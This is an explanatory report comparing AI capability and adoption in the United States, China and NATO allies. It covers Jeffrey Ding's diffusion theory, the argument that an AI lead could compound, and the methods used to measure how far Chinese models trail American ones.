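# AI capability and industrial use in the United States, China and NATO allies

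## What it means for a country to lead in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks that usually require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising a face or planning a delivery route. States are now competing mainly over general-purpose systems, each of which can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The United States and China build nearly all of the strongest ones. The other members of NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, build few, though several are rich countries with long traditions in science and industry.

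Politicians, companies and newspapers often ask which country is ahead in AI, but they seldom measure the same thing. CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, finds that the United States has the advantage in capability and capital, China has the advantage in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine, which belongs to neither the European Union (EU) nor NATO, has the fastest battlefield adoption. All three can be true because AI reaches an economy through several steps, and different countries are strong at different steps.

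### From chips to factories

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and sound. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes so that the model does better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which needs less computing but much more human labour.

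Running a trained model to answer a user's question is called inference, and it uses chips to compute the answer without changing the model's weights. A short answer takes little computing, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot, and newer "reasoning" systems need more per question because they write out intermediate steps before they reply. A country therefore needs chips both to train models and to run them. A country short of chips might still train a good model but struggle to offer it to everyone who wants it.

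Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. This affects comparisons between countries because a firm in Ohio can run a Chinese open-weight model on American machines without sending any queries to China.

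Developers can make an AI model if they have enough compute, electricity, data, skilled people and money. Before a steelworks can use the model, somebody has to build it into a product, connect it to the firm's records and persuade staff to work differently. If the task is physical, the firm also has to buy sensors and machines. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users through the whole economy, depends on thousands of such decisions in firms that have no AI researchers. Excelling at the earlier steps does not guarantee diffusion. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful it will be in real work.

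The United States leads in AI infrastructure and investment, but not in the share of people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Private investors there put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese figure, as Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index*. However, the *AI Index Report* ranks the United States only 24th in generative AI use, at 28.3% of the population, against 61% in Singapore. China leads in the number of research papers, patents and installations of industrial robots, but has only about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022, against 72% in the United States, according to an estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research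 group Epoch AI.

Some of these figures need careful interpretation, even as illustrations. Private investment figures exclude Chinese state funding. Lynch cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds with policy aims, deployed $912 billion between 2000 and 2023. That money went to many industries, including AI, so it cannot simply be added to the private total. The total number of researchers in a country also does not show how many are still arriving. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

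### Who is compared

This report compares the United States, China and the NATO allies, meaning NATO's members other than the United States. NATO lists 32 members, which leaves 31 allies, 23 of which are also in the EU. The other eight are the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Turkey, Iceland, Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

This third group is an awkward unit. NATO is a defence alliance, its members run their own economic policies, and few statistical offices compile AI figures for the alliance as a whole. EU or national figures often have to stand in. An EU average leaves out Britain and Canada, two of the allies with the most AI research, and it takes in Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, which are not in NATO. The choice can change a result noticeably when the numbers are small. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and two from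 Europe, one British and one French. Adding Canada's single model raises the allied total by half. (The same count lists Hong Kong separately from China, with one model.)

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fall outside all three groups, but all three groups depend on them. NATO classes Japan and South Korea as partners, which lack the decision-making authority of members, and Taiwan is neither a partner nor a member. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that American firms design. South Korean firms are the main makers of the fast memory these chips need, and Japanese firms supply materials and equipment to chip factories. China depends so heavily on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to fall further behind the American firm Nvidia in total output if the supply stops. Among NATO allies, the Netherlands is comparably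 important because the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. American strength in compute therefore depends partly on a network of suppliers, most of them in friendly countries and the most important in Taiwan, which China claims.

### The nationality of a model

An AI model is harder to assign to a country than a steelworks is. It could belong to the country where its developer has its headquarters, where its researchers work or where its servers stand, and published rankings do not all use the same rule. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, is a good test of how much the choice of rule matters.

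DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its headquarters were still in London in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so judged by the location of its headquarters, it is British. But it is also a unit of an American company. When Britain signed an agreement with the laboratory that winter, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* named Google LLC, at its Californian address, as the other party. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis, the laboratory's cofounder, was becoming its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California within the previous year, was taking over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and would report directly to Google's chief executive. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now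 holds it*, interpreted the change as a transfer of Google's AI leadership out of London.

Assigning models to countries by their researchers' affiliations hardly favours Britain in practice. Stanford HAI counts a model as French, for example, if even one of its paper's authors belongs to a French company or university, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. In its separate tally by organisation, it files DeepMind's work under Google. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists twelve notable models from Google and one from the United Kingdom, so at least eleven of Google's twelve did not count as British. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025) draws on the same source, Epoch AI's database, but uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. Under either method, an author's employer can matter more than the city where the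 author works.

Servers are the least stable basis for assigning AI to a country. Google runs data centres in many countries, and a question typed in Paris may go to a machine in Belgium or Iowa. Servers can also be in one country and belong to a company from another, as Amazon's servers near Frankfurt do. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, including Google, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and CEPA notes that European users still depend on such firms.

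Which country a laboratory should be assigned to depends on the purpose. The owner's country matters most if the question is which government can give the laboratory orders or cut off its customers, and by that measure Google DeepMind is American. The researchers' location matters more if the question is where skills build up and where people who leave the laboratory are likely to found companies. Britain does benefit from hosting DeepMind. Under the agreement, its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to get priority technical access to DeepMind's models. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, described DeepMind in Computer Weekly as "a firm with roots on both sides of the Atlantic". Most rankings don't record these split roots and count Britain's share of Gemini as American.

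### Strategy against a research lead

The dispute over how to measure AI leadership reflects a disagreement about what brings lasting advantage. JPMorganChase's research centre on geopolitics describes the United States as betting that having the most capable models will give it a strategic advantage nobody can challenge, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more in the end. Chan (2026) gives a similar account of China's aims in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In his view, Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one which, like electricity, many sectors can use and which keeps improving. He does not think their main aim is to build artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people at almost every mental task.

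This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Chan himself attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to constraints, above all limited access to compute and capital, so some of what looks like long-term planning may be a response to shortages. The United States also has a state strategy, which includes export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

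The main question is whether sustained state strategy does more than a current research lead to determine a country's standing in AI over the coming years. State strategy here means government goals for AI pursued over years with money, rules, procurement and training. A research lead means being first to produce the best models and methods. Standing has to include the use of AI as well as its production, because otherwise a research lead would amount to high standing by definition. No country has only strategy or only research, so comparing countries cannot cleanly separate their effects. However, the answer depends on four claims that evidence can support or weaken separately.

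Research leads in AI can erode quickly. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China a few months behind the United States, down from as much as five years, though this is a journalist's summary and not a test result. Leads plausibly erode because researchers publish and change employers, and because followers can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward. Overtaking the leader may therefore be quite a different problem from catching up to within a few months.

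If the gains from AI come mainly from wide use, the country that invents a model may profit less than the one whose hospitals, ports and machine shops put it to work. DW attributes to Washington the opposing view that control of the most advanced systems is likely to bring military, economic and technological dominance for years. Which view is right depends on how much the last few months of progress in capability are worth. They are probably worth very little to a firm that sorts invoices, but they could be worth a great deal to a team looking for flaws in another country's computer networks, even if nobody else in the economy uses the model. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, which complicates any direct comparison of how well each country spreads its own technology.

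Even if wide use of AI determines which country leads, governments might have little influence over it. The case for a national strategy therefore also depends on whether long-term policy can speed up adoption or build inputs such as chips and power stations. A state could be good at one of these and poor at the other. Rapid adoption after a national plan proves little by itself, because firms may adopt a useful tool without any encouragement. Showing that the policy had an effect requires evidence about what would have happened without it.

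The last claim, by contrast, is that a short research lead might compound, making the leading country more likely to stay ahead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that democracies have limited time to secure a large lead by 2028, through tighter controls on compute for Chinese laboratories, action against distillation and faster adoption at home. Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so its argument needs careful scrutiny, though that interest is no reason to dismiss it. Its proposals also rely on years of government action, so a lasting American lead under them would be partly the result of strategy. The most important mechanism would be AI that speeds up AI research, which Bengio and colleagues include among the plausible causes of dramatic acceleration before 2030. A laboratory with a better model could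 then use it to build the next one sooner. A lead of a few months at the right moment would be worth far more than the same lead in an ordinary year, and the speed at which earlier leads disappeared would be a poor guide to how long it might last.

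## Theories of technological leadership and their historical tests

Long before large AI models existed, scholars of international politics debated whether inventing a technology or using it widely matters more for economic leadership. They wanted to explain why Britain led the first industrial revolution, why the United States then overtook it, and why Germany and Japan, which looked like strong challengers, never took the lead. Leading-sector theory attributes these outcomes to which country dominated new industries, and diffusion theory to how widely each country used new technology. Supporters of the newer argument that a lead in AI could compound have little history to draw on, so they have to reason from how AI research works.

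### Dominating new industries

According to leading-sector theory, a technological revolution creates a few industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. These were textiles and steam engines in the first industrial revolution, and electricity and chemicals in the second. The country whose firms make the key inventions can come close to monopolizing these industries for a while. It sells worldwide, earns unusually high profits and turns its growth into political and military power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

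A government that accepts this theory will spend heavily on frontier research, train a small number of outstanding scientists and try to stop inventions from leaking abroad. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the theory's main critic in the debate about AI. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he describes American export controls on AI chips as a policy of this kind.

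People who share the theory can still disagree about who is winning. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding contrasts two assessments from 2020, both of which assumed that new inventions would settle the contest. Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, treated China as a serious challenger, emphasising its research spending, AI start-ups and internet companies. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford expected China to fall short because it could not produce fundamental breakthroughs.

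### Spreading a general-purpose technology

Ding's own theory, from his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, applies only to general-purpose technologies. These are useful in many sectors, but their full benefits depend on further inventions in the sectors that use them. Electricity raised productivity only after engineers improved power generation, factories reorganised their work and manufacturers developed appliances such as washing machines. In a South China Morning Post interview that Climateer Investing (2026) reposted, Ding points out that American productivity did not benefit until four decades after the first electric dynamo.

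One country can hardly keep every invention in such a broad field to itself, so Ding looks for the advantage later, when the technology is adapted to thousands of workplaces. That work takes a great many competent engineers and relatively few brilliant ones. The most important institutions are therefore those that widen the supply of engineering skill, which he calls "skill infrastructure". In the first industrial revolution these included mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night, and in the computer age they included university degree programs in computer science. Such training also makes engineering knowledge more systematic, and common methods and standards let a technique from one industry work in another. Training institutions and links between universities and companies also carry information between the people who develop a technology and the people who apply it. If the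 technology spreads this way, productivity rises across the economy and the country grows faster than its rivals.

Ding's British case concerns the spread of mechanisation through many trades. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarise his argument in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of four reviews with a reply by Ding. He argues that trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped machinery and the factory system spread quickly. Ding told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was not trying to explain the whole of Britain's rise. He asked how technology would have helped Britain to lead, if technology was what drove its rise. Empire, coal and finance could all have mattered as well.

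The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, fits leading-sector theory less well. German scientists and firms led the world in chemicals, the theory's standard example, yet the United States became the productivity leader. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and to interchangeable parts, both of which almost every branch of American industry could use. Even in chemicals, the United States did better than Germany at applying basic processes across many industries. This case is good evidence that a country can dominate a prominent new industry without becoming the leading economy. It is weaker evidence that diffusion made the difference, because the United States also had a larger home market and abundant land and minerals, which would have favoured mass production anyway.

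Japan provides the most precise test. In the 1980s it led in consumer electronics and was very strong in semiconductors, with support from an active industrial policy and from *keiretsu*, groups of allied companies. Many prominent commentators expected it to threaten American economic leadership, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that the problem was concentrated in industries that used information and communications technology intensively. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew much more slowly in those industries, while in industries that produced the technology it grew about as fast as in America. This pattern is consistent with poor uptake of the technology, but not with a shortage of inventions.

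Ding also ran a statistical test on a broader set of countries than the great powers. It relates a country's training of software engineers to its computerisation, so it covers only the first half of the theory, that skills lead to diffusion. Cause and effect could run both ways, since a country that buys many computers has good reason to train more programmers. The second half, that diffusion leads to economic leadership, still rests on only three industrial revolutions, so a different reading of any one of them would matter a lot.

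### Disputes over the history

The reviewers dispute the Japanese case most directly. David Kang, a specialist in international relations at the University of Southern California, argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whatever it did with computers. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, while Ding puts it at about half, which is closer to the census numbers. Ding says he measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. China's total output is now around 65% of the American level.

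The choice of measure greatly changes the comparison. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its output per person is about 16% of the American figure. Multiplying total output by output per person puts Japan at its peak at about 60% of the American level and China today at about 11%. This supports Ding's claim that Japan was a real challenger. But it also implies that Japan in the 1990s was more than five times as strong as China is now, relative to the United States, and few people in Washington would accept that description of the two rivalries.

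Kang's other explanation for Japan's stagnation is that its politicians and public were too comfortable to carry out economic reforms. General complacency should have slowed Japan's electronics makers too, so the difference between sectors favours Ding's explanation. However, weak competition among service firms could have caused both the slow uptake of computers and the slow growth. Slow diffusion would then be one step in a process that began with economic policy.

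Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, see a risk of circular reasoning. If scholars recognise good training institutions only because diffusion followed, no case could disprove the theory. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which institutional arrangements work, but replies that their form has changed over time while their function, to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge, has stayed the same. His reply describes the past fairly but gives an education minister little guidance on which institutions to build.

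Drezner makes a similar complaint about policy, arguing that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that gains decades away are of little use to a politician facing an election. He also finds the book "devoid of politics". Ding replies (in Drezner and colleagues) that researchers can make reasonable early guesses, for example by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. He adds that leaders can at least avoid doing harm, such as by turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers. On politics, he suggests that governments may find it hard to pursue wide diffusion because it helps many groups a little, while support for a single industry helps a smaller group a lot.

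Scholars disagree about what a state can do to spread a technology. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, reads Ding's book as an account of governments that design curricula and coordinate supply chains. Ding is more sceptical of central direction in his interview with China Leadership Monitor. He accepts that top-down methods can spread high-speed rail, but thinks small and medium-sized firms adopt a general-purpose technology only through market forces. On this view, a long-term state strategy for education could greatly improve a country's standing in AI, while a plan that assigned uses of AI to each industry would do much less.

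The theory implies that the NATO allies, few of which build frontier models, could still gain a lot from models they did not invent. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. But Wei and Solingen ask whether reliance on foreign platforms and standards might create bottlenecks, and Ding's historical cases provide little evidence about suppliers that can switch off a service remotely.

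Ding also told the senators that his argument applies less to military power, prestige and control of supply chains, where being first may count for more. Diffusion still matters to armed forces, because the first military to field a new system can be slow to spread it through its own units. But a country that lags in economic diffusion could gain a dangerous advantage from one well-guarded weapon.

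### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says that a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is strong at inventing and weak at spreading inventions. His historical example is the Soviet Union, which pioneered several technologies. Western observers overestimated its capabilities after the Second World War because they looked mainly at innovation. In the Senate testimony, he argued that observers were making the same mistake about China.

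Ding measured the deficit using the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of these into an innovation group, which includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and a diffusion group, which includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's rankings within each group, so a lower number is better. The table gives the results and other figures from the testimony.

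| Indicator | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 16 | 83 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
| Universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 159 | 29 |

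By this measure China was almost level with the United States in innovation and about 20 places behind in diffusion. The method is simple and easy to check, but part of China's deficit may come from the choice of indicators, since the United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places against China's 33. Countries with similar scores can also be 20 places apart in the rankings, and Ding himself decided which indicators belonged in which group.

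Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both universities and industry as Chinese researchers did. Ding's essay on the implementation gap cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. He also identifies barriers that the Chinese state created. Internet censorship and rules on where data must be stored have made it harder for small firms to use foreign cloud services. Draft regulations in April 2023 would have required developers of language models to verify that their training data were true, which is very difficult when the data come from much of the internet. The government later relaxed some of these provisions.

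Nearly all of these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and some are out of date. For example, Ding counted slow adoption of industrial robots as one sign of a deficit, but China now installs more of them than any other country. The measure is therefore best read as describing China around 2020, when its firms were still behind in adopting the technologies on which AI depends.

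### Ding's forecast since 2023

Ding made two forecasts that people often treat as one. The first was that the American lead in AI capabilities should last. In 2023 he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". The United States still leads, but the gap has since shrunk to months. The second forecast, in his book, was that the United States was better placed to train the broad base of people needed to spread AI through an economy. A smaller gap between the best models does not refute this, because having the best model matters little in the theory.

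He has maintained the second forecast. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues in October 2025, he called the United States "well positioned to win" the race to diffuse AI and criticised its policymakers for concentrating on keeping inventions from China. In January 2026, he stressed in the South China Morning Post that economic gains would come only after a long process of diffusion.

Early signs broadly support him, though they do not all concern the same kind of adoption. Chinese adoption rates remained significantly below those of the United States and other major markets in early 2026, according to The Wire China (2026). Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, also expect China to fall short, but they blame a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes has little reason to invest in AI,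 however many engineers it could hire. If they are right, China could still fall short even if it fixed its training system.

*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, takes a more favourable view of China's position. It finds that permissive licences and low prices are speeding up the worldwide use of Chinese models and helping Chinese laboratories to improve on one another's work. This spread does not fit easily into Ding's theory. If a machine-tool maker in Bavaria runs a Chinese open-weight model, the developer gains users and perhaps influence, but most of the productivity gain stays in Germany. Worldwide popularity would help China's economy most if the same low prices also persuaded Chinese firms to use AI.

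### How a lead of months could compound

The compounding-lead theory depends on four conditions. AI systems must be able to do a large share of AI research, including writing code, designing experiments and proposing new methods. Better systems must speed up this research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of further progress. The leading laboratory must keep its gains from rivals long enough to use them. It must also be able to turn better models into economic or military power before rivals catch up. If any of these conditions failed, the leader would have a good product but only an ordinary head start.

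A simple model shows why the second condition is uncertain. Suppose that *A* is the capability of the best AI and that its growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power *s − h*. The parameter *s* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, and *h* measures how quickly new advances become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *h*, but if *s* is smaller, progress slows down even when AI does all the research.

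Limited compute can make progress slow down when it would otherwise accelerate. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better AI does not immediately supply more chips. If the available compute stays fixed and experiments account for a share *k* of what drives progress, the exponent becomes *s(1 − k) − h*. For illustration, if *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 without a compute limit and progress accelerates, but with *k* = 0.6 it is −0.1 and progress slows. Nobody knows the real values with much precision, and fairly small differences in them determine whether progress explodes or slows.

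A lead can grow in capability or in time, and the two are easily confused. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and AI makes research four times as fast at the leading one, that laboratory makes two years of progress at the old pace in six months. The gap in capability becomes much larger, but the follower gets the same speed-up six months later and so remains six months behind. The delay lengthens only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more chips, more revenue or better secrecy. The controls that Anthropic proposes would create this kind of difference.

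A chip shortage could hold back the leader, but it may hold back China more. Engineers at a 2026 AI conference in China described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad, and they spend extra engineering effort making models run well on domestic chips. If automated research needs huge numbers of experiments, China could fall further behind even with equally good researchers.

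Real-world testing is another limit. A computer can check a lot of software in seconds, but a new drug has to be tested in patients, a battery through months of charging, and a weapon in field trials. Faster research would produce more candidates than laboratories and factories could test. A lead might then compound in software while the rest of the economy changed slowly, much as Ding expects. However, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it can replace workers and so drive its own diffusion. If AI could do the work of the engineers who adapt it to each workplace, it would ease the bottleneck Ding considers most important and could shorten the decades of delay he expects.

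The best-supported objection to the idea that AI leads compound is that followers can copy leaders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "narrowed dramatically in 2025", and that most leading Chinese laboratories openly publish details of their models. Followers also benefited from distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. This is evidence that leads were not yet compounding in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much more of the research. A leading laboratory could also keep its strongest model for internal use. Rivals would then have no outputs from it to copy, and outsiders who compared only public models would underestimate the gap.

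### Evidence that could separate the theories

Leading-sector theory would gain support if the country with the dominant AI firms grew faster than rivals that used AI just as widely. The profits from selling models and chips would have to be large enough to affect the whole economy. High share prices at a few companies would not be enough, since Japan's electronics firms did well before the country's productivity growth stalled.

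The best evidence on diffusion theory would come from repeating the Japanese comparison. Economists could separate the industries that produce AI from those that use it, such as retail, health care and logistics, and compare productivity growth in each country. The results would support Ding's theory if growth in the AI-using industries followed the breadth of engineering skills and had little to do with which country owned the best models. They would count against it if a country with widespread engineering skills and AI use saw no productivity gain over several decades. Because that would take so long to observe, the theory is hard to refute soon.

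Evidence for or against the compounding theory should appear much sooner. If the theory is right, the leading laboratory's yearly progress should accelerate as AI takes over more of the research, by more than its extra chips can explain. Followers should also fall further behind in capability, despite distillation and published methods. If AI came to do most of the research at the leading laboratories, but Chinese models still matched theirs a few months later and the gap had not grown, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

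Since the United States currently has the best models and a large lead in compute, strong American growth would fit more than one theory. Countries with an uneven mix of strengths would be more informative. A NATO ally that built no frontier models but used AI widely and raised its productivity faster than the United States would support Ding's theory. If China took the lead in models while its service firms stagnated, it would repeat Japan's experience.

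## Tests of the best models from each country

A capability gap is how far one country's best model trails another's, usually measured in months. In 2026, analysts estimated that Chinese models were anywhere from six weeks to eight months behind American ones, and their estimates sometimes differed widely even for the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from which abilities they tested and how they converted test scores into months.

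### Ratings from human votes

Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons.

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI described this as a lead of 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". A 39-point difference implies that the American model should win about 56% of comparisons between the two (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56). The percentage lead means little, because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every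 rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted win rate.

The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, even a narrow lead of 39 points represents a delay of roughly five months.

Arena measures what visitors like, which includes tone and layout as well as correctness. Two models may both answer an ordinary request well, so the votes can hide a large difference on hard tasks. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can gain an advantage by privately testing several variants of a model and by training on Arena data. A high rating may therefore partly reflect a developer's efforts to adapt its model to Arena.

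### Indices that merge many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as graduate-level science questions or bugs to fix in real software. Each benchmark covers only a few skills and is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they solve nearly all of it, so analysts combine results from many.

Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for human exams. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A computer then finds the numbers that best predict all the observed scores. Models can be compared even if they took different tests, and success on a hard benchmark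 counts as evidence of greater capability than success on an easy one.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten benchmarks with weights that the firm chooses. By scaling01's count in July 2026, 58% of the weight was on short coding problems and on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. The index therefore indicates everyday usefulness better than general capability. Lambert (2026, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*) adds that developers can build practice environments that closely resemble the index's tests. He thinks Chinese laboratories can keep up on such tests but will find it harder in fields such as law and accounting, where useful training data are more private.

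### Government tests with unpublished questions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests. It downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on rented servers. It includes some tasks that developers can't have seen to guard against contamination, which is when test questions end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more capable.

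CAISI also uses item response theory, in a version that describes each task only by its difficulty. A model with capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))). CAISI scales the scores so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

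### From scores to months

The simplest way to measure a lag from scores is to count the time since the leader's models first reached the follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

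The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, so measuring just after a Chinese release gives a smaller number than measuring later. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot AI had offered paid access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was about 52 days. The earlier date is better for comparing countries because people could already use the model.

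Under a slightly different rule, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. CAISI fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models and compares the lines. A line is less sensitive to chance differences in release dates, but is slow to reflect a single model that breaks from the trend.

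The gap between two models can widen in points before it widens in months. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points since January, and that this amounted to four months. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures are compatible because the frontier rises in jumps. When the leader releases a much stronger model, the gap in points widens that day, while the gap in months widens only as time passes.

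Kimi K3.1 Pro's first weeks followed this pattern. At its launch, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that it would cut the gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), but the lag in Raschka's calculation had grown by only a month.

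### Results from 2023 to December 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

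Many later studies compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. This is usually a fair substitute, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not. But it can leave out a strong Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private. In March 2026, the top Chinese model listed by Stanford HAI was ten Arena points above GLM-5, the best open-weight model.

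CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, put the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the lag at 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
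| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

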